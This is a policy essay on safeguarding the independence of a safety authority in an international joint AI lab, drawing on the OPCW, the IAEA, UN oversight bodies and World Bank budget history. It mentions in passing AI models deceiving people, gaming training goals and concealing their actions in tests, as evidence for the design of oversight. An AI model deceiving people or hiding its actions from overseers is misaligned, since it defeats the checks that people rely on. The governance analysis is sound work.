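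These figures all measure representation, not whether a mixed staff makes better decisions or whether governments accept those decisions more readily. The case for geographical balance in a safety authority depends largely on those two effects. A joint lab could collect some evidence by recording how often each member votes as their home government wanted, but with a small board and a few dozen votes a year, it would take years to distinguish loyalty from honest agreement.

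### Choosing experts who disagree

"Merit" is harder to define for AI risk than for aviation. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts on her board, but she says there is little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to make powerful AI systems behave as intended. She quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible".

Because qualified researchers disagree about how hard AI safety is, a government can influence the board without breaking a merit rule. If it wants fast approvals, it can nominate excellent researchers who think the problem is easy, and if it wants delay, it can nominate equally good ones who think it is nearly impossible. Either group would pass any test of competence, and their votes would be fairly predictable.

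A selection panel could judge candidates on skills that do not depend on their views about how hard alignment is, such as designing tests, finding flaws in a safety case or forecasting accurately. It could also ask each candidate which results would change her mind. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that alignment is probably hard if developers keep failing to stop models from deceiving people or gaming their training goals, and probably easier if methods that prevent this keep working as models grow. Even a distinguished candidate is a poor choice for a body that has to judge evidence if she cannot name any result that would change her mind.

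Even with such a panel, the board should include people with different expectations. Its members also need different specialties, because an expert on training methods may know little about computer security or biological weapons.

### Rules that protect an appointment

Each of the usual rules guards against a particular kind of influence, and each has a weakness.

| Rule | What it guards against | Main weakness |
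|---|---|---|
| An outside scientific academy nominates the candidates | Governments choosing loyal or unqualified people | The academy may itself favor one country or one view of AI risk |
| No state or party may have more than a set number of members | One government controlling the vote | Allied states can combine their votes |
| Members serve one long term | Members trying to please whoever could reappoint them | A bad choice stays for years |
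| Terms end in different years | A new government or council replacing everyone at once | A council that is slow to fill seats always has vacancies |
| Members may not work for the lab or a member government for some years afterwards | Members deciding with their next employer in mind | Good candidates may decline the post |
| Members serve in a personal capacity | Governments giving their nationals instructions | A member may still depend on a ministry for the next job |

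The UN's budget advisory committee illustrates the last weakness. According to the United Nations' *About the ACABQ*, the General Assembly appoints the committee's 21 members "in their individual capacities", for three years, on a broad geographical basis. The committee's chairman in 2025 had joined Brazil's foreign service in 2006, according to his United Nations biography. That does not show that he took instructions from Brazil, but a diplomat who expects to return to his ministry has a reason to consider its wishes, even when he serves in an individual capacity. A ban on later government employment would remove that reason, but it would also exclude most career civil servants. The lab could make the ban fairer by paying former members while it lasts.

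Most international organizations could do more to protect their executive heads from pressure by members. InDepthNews reports that nearly all limit heads to two terms, as the UN's inspection unit recommends, while the IAEA's Statute sets no limit. A two-term limit prevents someone from staying indefinitely, but a head in a first term still needs members' votes to serve a second. A single term of, for example, eight years would allow the same total service as two four-year terms without a re-election campaign.

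Staggering terms works best when the terms are long. Suppose a board has nine members with nine-year terms, one of which ends each year, and needs six votes to approve a model. A council that wanted six compliant members would have to wait for six vacancies, which would take at least five years. With six-year terms and three seats opening every two years, it would need only two rounds of appointments, two years apart. But long terms can leave members' knowledge out of date. Someone who began a nine-year term in 2017 would have started before OpenAI released its first GPT model. Regular research leave might keep members up to date.

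Limiting how many members can come from one political party makes sense when one government appoints several members, as the United States might in a lab it dominated. But this doesn't replace a limit on members from each country, because both parties may want the same national advantage.

### Nine seats and five states

Suppose five states, A to E, have to fill a board of nine. An independent panel ranks 30 qualified candidates, most of them from A and B. The top nine are five people from A, three from B and one from C. The highest-ranked candidate from D is 12th, and the only one from E is 26th.

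The states could choose members on merit alone, choose them on merit with at most three per state, or give A, B, C and D two seats each and E one. The table shows the worst case, in which all members vote as their governments want. Approving a model takes six of the nine votes, so four members can block it.

| Rule | Seats for A, B, C, D and E | Lowest-ranked member | Fewest states that can approve a model | Can one state block it? |
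|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit alone | 5, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 9th | Two | Yes, A |
| Merit with a cap of three | 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 13th | Two | No |
| Quota | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 26th | Three | No |

If the members were independent, choosing them on merit alone would give the best board. But if they were not, it would let A block any model by itself and pass anything that needed only a simple majority, such as a change in the reporting rules. The cap removes both powers by replacing the candidates ranked 7th and 9th with those ranked 12th and 13th. This does little harm to the quality of the board, because no panel can judge people accurately enough for that difference in rank to matter much.

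The quota loses more expertise than the cap, because the candidates ranked 22nd and 26th get seats, but it also prevents A and B from pushing a model through together. Whether that protection is worth the loss depends on how steeply quality falls down the list. Lowering the cap to two members per state would produce the same result as the quota rather than a compromise, because five states could then supply only ten people for nine seats.

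The cap of three is probably the best starting point for a joint lab, but E gets no seat and may doubt the board's decisions. As a remedy, E could nominate a highly ranked expert from a country outside the lab, just as a state may nominate someone other than its own national as director general of the IAEA. The cap should also count the countries of members' recent employers, because a citizen of C who has spent ten years at a company in A may have closer ties to A than to C.

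### The dismissal of José Bustani

Careful appointment rules are of little use if a government can remove a member who annoys it. The best-documented case is José Bustani's. Bustani, a Brazilian, headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. The treaty bars the organisation's head and staff from taking instructions from governments, much as the UN Charter does for UN staff. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the member states appointed him in May 1997 for four years. In 2000, a year before his term ended, they renewed it by acclamation until May 2005.

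In February 2002 the United States asked José Bustani, director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to resign. The United States was a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, and it accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale, among other things. When he stayed, it asked the Executive Council, the smaller of the OPCW's two governing bodies, to pass a motion of no confidence in him. The motion failed on 21 March, with 17 members in favour, 5 against and 18 abstaining.

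The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, in which all member states can vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. As Stanič (2004) explains, the Council had needed two-thirds of all its members, but the Conference needed only two-thirds of those present and voting. Abstentions, which had helped to save him in March, therefore had no effect in April, and he was dismissed by the votes of fewer than half of the 98 states that took part.

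Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. He argued that the Conference had yielded to political pressure and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW replied that the tribunal had no power to review the dismissal because it was a political decision.

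The tribunal rejected that defence in July 2003. It held that ending an official's term early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political. It called the Conference's stated reasons "extremely vague". It also said that a fixed term protects the independence of an organization's head, who would be vulnerable to pressure if the states that appoint him could dismiss him at will. It accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after he had defended himself before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani never had the chance to do.

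The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded him his pay until May 2005, less what he had already received on leaving. It also awarded him 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 in costs. He had asked for a million in moral damages, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme to help developing countries.

None of this put him back in office. He had not asked for reinstatement, and the judgment came almost 15 months after the vote. By his account, the OPCW had found his successor within two months. The damages also had to come from the organization's common budget, not from the government that had demanded his removal. For a state with billions invested in an AI lab, about three years of one official's salary would be a small price for removing an obstacle.

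*The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* describes the ruling more favorably, as strengthening the autonomy of international organizations. The ruling gave later officials a useful precedent, but the tribunal's remedies are still slow and mostly financial. Third World Network reports that in February 2026 the tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization to pay three months' salary to two deputy heads whose contracts had ended early, and that the order came nearly five years after they received notice.

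### Making removal harder to misuse

The chemical weapons treaty sets out how to appoint a director-general but has no express provision for dismissing one. Member states dismissed Bustani anyway, so a joint lab's treaty should state the grounds for removal. Misconduct, incapacity and persistent neglect of the job are reasonable grounds, but an unpopular veto is not.

An independent panel should hear the case against a member before any vote to remove her, and she should keep her seat in the meantime. A hearing would also help governments with a genuine complaint. The American charges against Bustani may have been partly right, but no impartial body examined them before the vote, and the tribunal later ruled on the procedure without deciding whether they were true. If the panel upholds a charge, removal should require the votes of two-thirds of all member states, so that an abstention counts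 in the member's favor.

The treaty should also reduce what a government gains from dismissing a member. If the academy that nominated her also nominates her replacement, the new member may not vote more favorably to the government. Any refusal she supported should stay in force until her seat is filled and the board decides otherwise. These rules would have to bind the states, because a President dismissed a US nuclear commissioner in 2025 despite a law that limited the grounds for dismissal. Because removing one member of a board of nine leaves eight who know why she refused, the rules would also work better for a board than for a single head like Bustani.

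## How independent the IAEA's inspectors are

Rules on appointment and removal protect the people who make safety judgements, but those people also need access to evidence and someone to act on their conclusions. The IAEA has dealt with both problems for more than half a century. Its safeguards department checks that states are not using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. The agency has safeguards agreements with 182 countries, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025). Its inspectors judge the governments that own and pay for the agency, much as a joint lab's safety authority would judge its sponsors' project.

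### From a measurement to the Security Council

The IAEA's Statute sets out a chain that looks almost automatic:

1. Inspectors visit nuclear facilities, measure the material and compare the results with the state's records.
2. The secretariat, meaning the agency's permanent staff, works out whether anything is missing and whether the state's explanations are credible.
3. The Director General passes any report of non-compliance to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit.
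4. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement. A simple majority of those voting is enough.
5. If it has, the Board tells the state to correct the problem and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
6. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes this.

*IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) explains that noncompliance reporting is much looser in practice. A Director General may try to settle a problem with the state first. The Board may ask for more inspections instead of deciding, partly because governments are reluctant to report a fellow member. The Board reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action.

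Inspectors can establish that a state failed to declare some uranium, but whether this was carelessness or part of a weapons programme is a matter of judgement, and the IAEA's members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counts six states that the Board has found in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities, but the Board did not find them in non-compliance. Carlson points to poor training and weak national regulators in both countries, which suggests mistakes rather than a plan to build weapons. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* instead argues that both were effectively cases of non-compliance. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to show whether the Board treated the two countries fairly.

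The Director General's choice of words can also be political. In 2003, after inspectors found that Iran had hidden nuclear work, the Bush administration pressed the secretariat to call this "non-compliance", which would have helped send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and wanted to avoid that finding. The agency's lawyers told Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, that he could decide whether and when to use the term, and he wrote of "breaches" instead.

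Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, approves of this choice of wording because it made the Board take responsibility for the finding. That seems right, although any wording would have helped one group of governments against another. A safety authority in a joint lab could avoid the problem by defining its terms before the first dispute. If the treaty specified that a model fails when it conceals its actions in more than a set share of tests, nobody would have to decide under pressure whether to use the word "fail".

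### What the law gives inspectors and what it withholds

Like the UN Charter, the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff from taking instructions from any government. But the Director General is also "subject to the control of the Board", so governments may direct him collectively through the Board, but not individually. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA safeguards under pressure*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf similarly says that member states fund the agency and instruct its head, so critics should distinguish what the staff do from what the members do.

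The Statute also describes sweeping rights of access, but Carlson explains that these apply only as far as a state's own agreement includes them. Most states' agreements follow a 1972 model, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, which is considerably more restrictive.

| Question | Statute | Model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors? | The agency, after consulting the state | The agency, with the state's consent |
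| Where may they go? | Everywhere necessary to account for the material | On routine inspections, only to agreed "strategic points" |
| How often may they go? | At all times | As seldom as is effective, with a maximum of 50 person-days a year for a reactor |
| How much notice must they give? | None mentioned | Usually a day or a week, though some visits may be unannounced |

If routine inspections leave questions open, the agency can request a special inspection of other places, which requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses and the Board considers the matter urgent, the Board can call on the state to open the site at once, but it cannot open the site by force.

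Inspectors also have no power to stop anything. An inspector who saw technicians moving uranium towards a secret plant could only report it. The model agreement forbids inspectors to operate a facility or direct its staff to carry out any operation. The agreement's stated aim is to detect the misuse of nuclear material in time and to deter it through the risk of detection.

The agreement is stronger on the burden of proof. After giving a state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, the Board can act if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. The Board doesn't have to establish that the state is building a weapon, so a government cannot clear itself by keeping the inspectors out. In the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, a state can take most disputes to arbitration, but not this kind of finding.

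### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq accepted safeguards in 1972. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors checked the material it had declared and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at the site they had been visiting. Their routine work had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, not whether they were complete, so they had missed the programme even though nobody had bribed or intimidated them.

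Then the Security Council gave the inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq and to destroy or remove what they found. When they seized documents about the weapons programme in September 1991, Iraqi officials trapped them in a Baghdad car park for four days, but let them leave with the papers after the Council intervened. The inspectors had more power than before the war because Iraq had lost and was under sanctions, but they were no more independent.

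The discovery also changed safeguards elsewhere. The Board recognized that the agency had to check whether a state's declarations were complete, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. Some of the new methods for doing this needed a new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places at short notice, but only in states that agree to it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, states have an incentive to cooperate because the agency can consider inspecting their less sensitive facilities less often once it concludes that they have declared everything.

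North Korea was the first hard test of special inspections. Its agreement took effect in 1992, and the agency's samples soon indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

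The inspectors and the Board had done their jobs within two months, but the Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. An agreement with the United States in 1994 froze North Korea's plutonium production and postponed the inspection of the two sites, which never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The freeze may have delayed the weapon by years, so diplomacy achieved something the inspectors could not.

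### Contradicting the largest contributor

The best evidence of the agency's independence comes from early 2003. The US government claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. It cited aluminium tubes that it believed were for enriching uranium. There were also documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the tubes were probably for rockets and the documents were not authentic. Three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived programme.

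Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March, and US investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

The United States paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, and a year earlier it had secured Bustani's dismissal from the chemical weapons organization. ElBaradei still contradicted the United States and kept his job. Washington opposed a third term for him but gave up, and the Board reappointed him in 2005. Other powerful members, including France and Russia, opposed the war, which probably helped him. A safety authority may find it easier to resist one large sponsor when its sponsors disagree. The inspectors were experienced and their report was honest and correct, but it did not stop the United States, the agency's largest contributor, from going to war as planned.

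### Iran removes the inspectors

Iran has been under comprehensive safeguards since May 1974 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974). In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group for the country. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called this disproportionate and unprecedented, but conceded that the agreement formally allowed it. A state can object to an inspector at any time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency can refer them to its Board. A government can therefore remove the inspectors who know its facilities best without refusing inspections themselves.

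The next confrontation began with a report the Board requested in November 2024. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) says the 22-page report gave new details on undeclared nuclear material and equipment. Grossi told the Board on 9 June 2025 that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

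Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. *Grossi*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, quotes the foreign ministry's spokesman as saying that the law requires every inspection request to be coordinated with the Supreme National Security Council. Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* reports that inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities after an agreement in Cairo in September. They did not return to the bombed facilities.

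A second war began on 28 February 2026. By mid-September the agency had carried out no inspections in Iran for more than six months, apart from visits to the Bushehr power plant. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA’s Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026).

The referral did not reopen the sites. In a 13 November report, quoted in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency wrote that it could not conclude there had been "no diversion of declared nuclear material". Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged facilities until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) adds that the agency does not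 know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

Iran has a serious argument that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" under attack, reported in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran's deputy foreign minister also suspected that the IAEA wanted to inspect the sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

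The model agreement provides for such a case by letting a state restrict access in unusual circumstances, but the state must promptly work out with the agency another way to do the checks. Carlson gives a major safety problem as an example and notes that, as of 2022, no state had used the clause. The November report similarly encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". Refusing access until the war has definitively ended goes well beyond what the clause allows.

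The loss also grows with time. In September Grossi said the agency was losing its "institutional memory" of the programme, according to Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã* (2026). The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had been due to visit it on the day the strikes began, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports.

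### Accusations from both sides

American officials thought the agency too trusting of Iraq and too slow to condemn Iran, while Iran accuses it of serving the United States. In September 2026 the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman said Grossi had let technical reporting become part of the political justification for military action. The newspaper Iran Daily complains that the agency has failed to respond decisively to attacks on sites under its safeguards.

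Grossi's public statements do not fit the accusation well. Days after the first strikes in June 2025, he said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. In October 2026 he told the Security Council that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Neither statement helped those who wanted more strikes. But the agency cannot control how governments use its findings, and the timing of the Board's 2025 vote made the accusation easy to believe. The safety authority in a joint lab would have the same problem if a member state cited one of its warnings as a reason to seize the lab's processors.

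The IAEA has been accused of applying a double standard to evidence. Its 2011 report on North Korea drew on an American scientist's account of his visit to a nuclear site there. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reports that some in Vienna objected to this use of unverified third-party information, because the secretariat had declined to use such material when Arab states asked about Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency has different duties there. That difference doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a rule on what counts as evidence persuades people only if it applies to every country.

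Secrecy makes these accusations difficult to settle. The model agreement bars the agency from publishing most of what it learns, and even a summary needs the consent of the states concerned. Findlay wants the agency to publish its annual report on how well each state complies. Publication would let outsiders check whether the agency treats similar cases alike. Governments on the Board would also find it harder to ignore a friendly country's weak record.

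Divisions on the Board have also grown. According to Findlay, the share of members voting for a finding of non-compliance fell steadily from case to case, and more abstained. He attributes this partly to a split between Western and non-aligned states, and partly to evidence becoming more technical and ambiguous. Hibbs (2020) warned in *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* that disagreement between Russia and the United States might hinder verification in Iran.

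### Who pays for the inspections

The regular budget comes from compulsory contributions. The Board and the General Conference, in which all members vote, must each approve it by two-thirds of those voting. If all 35 Board members vote, the Board needs 24 votes to approve a budget but only 18 to find a state non-compliant, so it can be harder for the Board to fund more inspectors than to make such a finding.

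From the mid-1980s until 2003, member states barely raised the agency's regular budget beyond inflation, although it had to take on work in Iraq, North Korea and the successor states of the Soviet Union. By the early 2020s, safeguards received roughly 150 million euros a year from this budget. That is an average of less than a million euros for each country with a safeguards agreement, though the agency spends far more on countries with large nuclear industries.

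Voluntary contributions cover part of the remainder. They paid for much of the modernization of the agency's laboratories near Vienna and much of the extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the Statute, such money goes into a general fund, and the Board and the General Conference decide how to use it. In practice, donors often specify a purpose, so a rich government can increase the scrutiny of a country it distrusts. This affects which measurements the agency can afford to make, though it does not make them wrong. It also gives the inspected state a reason to call the inspectors biased.

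### What a joint lab would have to add

A joint lab's inspectors would have an advantage over the IAEA's in that they would be examining the lab's own work, and the members could agree in advance to make access a condition of running it. The IAEA's Statute contains a precedent for this kind of internal inspection. Its drafters expected the agency to store and supply nuclear material itself, so they had its inspectors check the agency's own operations as well. If the inspectors find a failure there, the agency must correct it "forthwith", without needing any state's consent. However, the clause leaves the correction to the management that caused the failure.

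The most useful IAEA rule for a joint lab to borrow is the one on the burden of proof, but the lab should add an automatic consequence. When the IAEA cannot verify what a state is doing, the state's nuclear work can continue while governments debate. In a joint lab, permission for a training run could lapse if the safety authority could not complete its checks by a fixed date. Management would then have a reason to let the inspectors in, and stopping the run would not require a council vote.

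The lab should limit member states' control over individual inspectors more strictly than the IAEA does. A member state could have 30 days to object to a new inspector, as in the model agreement, but an independent panel should hear any later objection. The inspector should keep working until a replacement has learned the job. This matters most for a country that hosts one of the lab's data centres, because it could otherwise keep an inspector out by refusing a visa.

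A host state willing to break these rules could surround the data centre with troops, keep the inspectors out and continue training, as Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of its damaged nuclear sites. The other members would need some power of their own over the training run, such as control of processors elsewhere or of part of the encrypted model weights.

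## Ring-fenced budgets for safety bodies

A government can leave a safety authority short of money even if it cannot dismiss the authority's members or turn away its inspectors. The authority then keeps its legal powers but has fewer people to read safety cases and fewer processors for its tests. The usual remedy is a ring-fenced budget, which the lab cannot cut, delay or redirect.

An open budget cut is the easiest kind of pressure to notice, because somebody has to propose it. Other kinds leave the approved budget unchanged. The lab's finance office might release the money in September, too late to hire testers for a model due in June. A lab-wide hiring freeze would stop the authority from replacing people who leave. A donor might earmark its money for tests on biological weapons, so that none of it could pay for tests on loss of control.

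An AI lab can also withhold computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling very advanced AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Unnamed sources told Fortune that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team did research and had no veto, but a safety authority that relied on the lab's computers could have the same problem.

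### Who sets the budgets of existing bodies

| Body | Who proposes the budget | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Office of Internal Oversight Services | The Secretary-General, after the office's own request | The General Assembly | Mostly member states, but some of the programmes it audits pay fees |
| World Bank's Inspection Panel and Independent Evaluation Group | The two bodies themselves | The bank's Board | The World Bank Group |
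| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The President, after the commission's own request | Congress | Mostly the companies it regulates |
| World Health Organization | The Director-General | The World Health Assembly, though donors decide what their gifts are for | Member states and other donors |

### The UN's auditors

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits programmes and investigates misconduct. Its head serves a single five-year term, and the Secretary-General can remove her only for cause and with the General Assembly's approval. OIOS (2026) describes itself as operationally independent.

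GAO's *United Nations* (2006) found that the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) drew on the regular budget and 12 other sources, and could hardly move money between them to address new risks. Some UN programmes paid for each piece of work, so their managers could avoid an audit by declining to fund it. In May 2001 the office in charge of the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food and medicine, refused a request for two resident investigators. An inquiry later found that billions of dollars had been misused. Two investigators might not have uncovered this, but the refusal made it less likely that anyone would. OIOS also could not make the programme pay for finished investigations, and 40% of the $2 million billed was in dispute.

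The General Assembly then created an Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which compares what OIOS asks for with what the Secretary-General proposes and gives its own view. According to GAO's *UN Internal Oversight* (2011), the committee sometimes supported OIOS and sometimes found its resources sufficient or excessive. It could not settle funding disputes with the governing bodies of separately run programmes. OIOS also had trouble using the money it got. In July 2011, 62 of its 327 posts were vacant, including 30% of those for investigating peacekeeping, and the UN's outside auditor found that staff shortages had hampered its audit plans.

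The UN's cash crisis was a harder test. The UN can spend only what its members pay, and some large contributors have paid late or not at all. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the regular budget could run out of cash by July. He had already proposed a smaller 2026 budget, with reduction targets for the whole Secretariat. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025) shows that OIOS would lose 41 of 264 posts, or 15.5%, in line with cuts elsewhere. Internal audit would lose the most, 21 of 113. OIOS expected its audits, evaluations and misconduct investigations to take longer.

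The committee did not object to the cut, although it was worried about a growing number of investigations and said OIOS might need more money later. A budget cut does not reduce the amount of misconduct to investigate, even if it looks fair because every office is cut equally. A committee that only advises will also find it hard to ask for an exception while everyone else is losing staff.

Some offices fared worse. IDPC's *UN80 reform* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General proposed eliminating 105 posts at the UN human rights office, and that the 21-member budget advisory committee described earlier recommended cutting a further 11%. IDPC opposes the cuts and says the committee regularly reduces human rights budgets. A joint lab's council could similarly use a budget committee to punish a safety authority, without any member having to vote against safety.

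### Reporting to the World Bank's Board

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group judges whether the bank's projects have achieved their aims. Its Inspection Panel investigates complaints from people harmed by those projects. Both answer to the Board, where member states are represented, rather than to management.

The Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* requests $50.0 million for the 2027 financial year, up from a budget of $39.6 million four years earlier. But the group's share of the World Bank Group's administrative budget fell from 1.01% in 2018 to 0.91% in 2026. At its 2018 share, it would get more than $54 million in 2027. The share fell because the rest of the organization grew faster, so no one had to propose a cut.

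The group's workload is also growing. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the bank's private investment arm, plans to review all its mature investments instead of about 40% of them. The evaluators, who support the change, will have to check about 300 of these reviews a year instead of 80. They estimated that the extra checking would cost around $3 million over two years but asked for only $1 million, hoping to save the rest through automation and simpler procedures. They also plan 13 major reports instead of 14. An AI lab could similarly overload its safety authority by doubling the number of models it submits.

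The Inspection Panel has a looser guarantee. The World Bank's *2025 Accountability Resolution* (2025) provides it with "such budgetary resources as shall be sufficient to carry out its activities", which leaves room to argue about what is sufficient. Under an earlier World Bank resolution, the Accountability Mechanism Secretary prepared the Panel's budget request with the Panel's chair. According to the Inspection Panel (2025), the Board abolished the Secretary's post in January 2025, partly to make the process more independent.

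The Panel spent roughly 10% to 15% less than its budget between 2022 and 2025, according to the *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) by a task force on merging the bank's complaints bodies, so money was not its main problem. The IFC's complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, had even more resources, with about $15 million and 43 staff, but they did not protect its findings. In June 2026 the Board overruled the office's conclusion that the IFC had broken its own policies in Cambodia, and the office's head resigned, according to the Bank Information Center's *BIC’s Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026). The Center, which campaigns for people affected by the bank's projects, calls the decision illegitimate.

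The same month, the Board decided to merge the Panel, the Ombudsman and the Dispute Resolution Service. World Bank (2026) says the new body will report directly to the Board. But the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) points out that the Board approved the merger before anyone had written the policy framework. Unless that framework gives investigations their own budget, the head of the new body could move money from investigating complaints to settling them.

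### Fees and gifts

US law requires reactor operators and other licence holders to cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. Although the regulator is funded by the industry it oversees, licence holders owe the money whether or not it approves their plans. The managers in the Oil-for-Food programme, by contrast, could refuse to pay for oversight.

Fees give the commission less protection from politicians, since Congress still decides how much it may spend. They also make the commission dependent on the size of the industry. In the 2010s companies dropped plans for new reactors and closed some old ones, and the commission cut its staff, partly because the remaining operators complained about the cost. A joint lab's safety authority would have only one operator to charge. A yearly charge would be better than a fee for each review, which would give the lab a reason to request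 fewer reviews.

In the early 2020s the World Health Assembly approved the whole budget of the World Health Organization (WHO), but donors decided which parts of it got money. Members' compulsory contributions supplied less than a fifth of the budget, and donors earmarked most of the rest for particular programmes or places. In 2022 the members agreed to raise compulsory contributions in steps to half of the core budget. When the United States, one of the largest donors, announced in January 2025 that it would leave, WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and cut staff. Member states' gifts also pay for part of the IAEA's inspections. A safety authority could limit donors' influence by refusing earmarked gifts or by capping them at, for example, 10% of its income.

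### When a member withholds a quarter of the money

In 2005 the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services proposed a single source of funding, and its officials told the US Government Accountability Office that they would prefer a fixed percentage of the UN budget, held in a trust fund. A joint lab's treaty could similarly reserve a fixed share of the lab's budget for its safety body.

Suppose the lab's approved annual budget is $10 billion and the safety authority is entitled to 1% of it, or $100 million. A member that pays a quarter of the budget withholds its contribution in anger over a veto, so only $7.5 billion arrives. If the lab cuts all funding in proportion, the authority gets $75 million. If the authority has first call on contributions, so that the lab must pay it before anyone else, it gets the full $100 million.

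The difference matters much more to the authority than to the lab. If the authority spends $60 million on salaries that it cannot quickly reduce, a proportional cut of $25 million leaves it $15 million for tests and outside experts instead of $40 million. If the authority has first call on funds, the rest of the lab loses that $25 million instead, which is about a third of 1% of what it would have under a proportional cut.

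The treaty would have to define what the 1% is a percentage of. If it were 1% of the money received, the authority would get only $75 million, even if it were paid first. If the definition left out gifts, members could pay $4 billion of their contributions as gifts for particular training runs, and the authority's share would fall to $60 million while the lab trained as much as before. The base should be the approved budget plus gifts, including any computing time that members donate.

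Having first claim on the lab's funds does not help the authority if hardly any money arrives, so it also needs a reserve. Six months' spending, or $50 million in this example, would cover a fairly long dispute. The UN makes saving difficult by crediting unspent money back to its members, even when the money went unspent because some members had not paid. A joint lab should let the authority keep unspent money, up to a limit, in an account that the director cannot freeze. It should also exempt the authority from general hiring freezes.

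A budget set for several years would give governments fewer occasions to threaten a cut. The Independent Evaluation Group already shows the Board indicative figures for later years, and its 2027 request matches the figure it announced earlier. But it kept to that figure even though its workload grew faster than expected. A joint lab could allow increases during the period by a simple majority of the council and require two-thirds for a cut. If the council could not agree on a new budget, the old one would continue, adjusted for inflation.

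The 1% figure is only an illustration. The Independent Evaluation Group gets slightly less than 1%. In 2009 OIOS had about $50 million a year, a third of 1% of the roughly $15 billion spent by the organizations it oversaw. Neither body has to run experiments on expensive hardware, so an AI safety authority would probably need a larger share.

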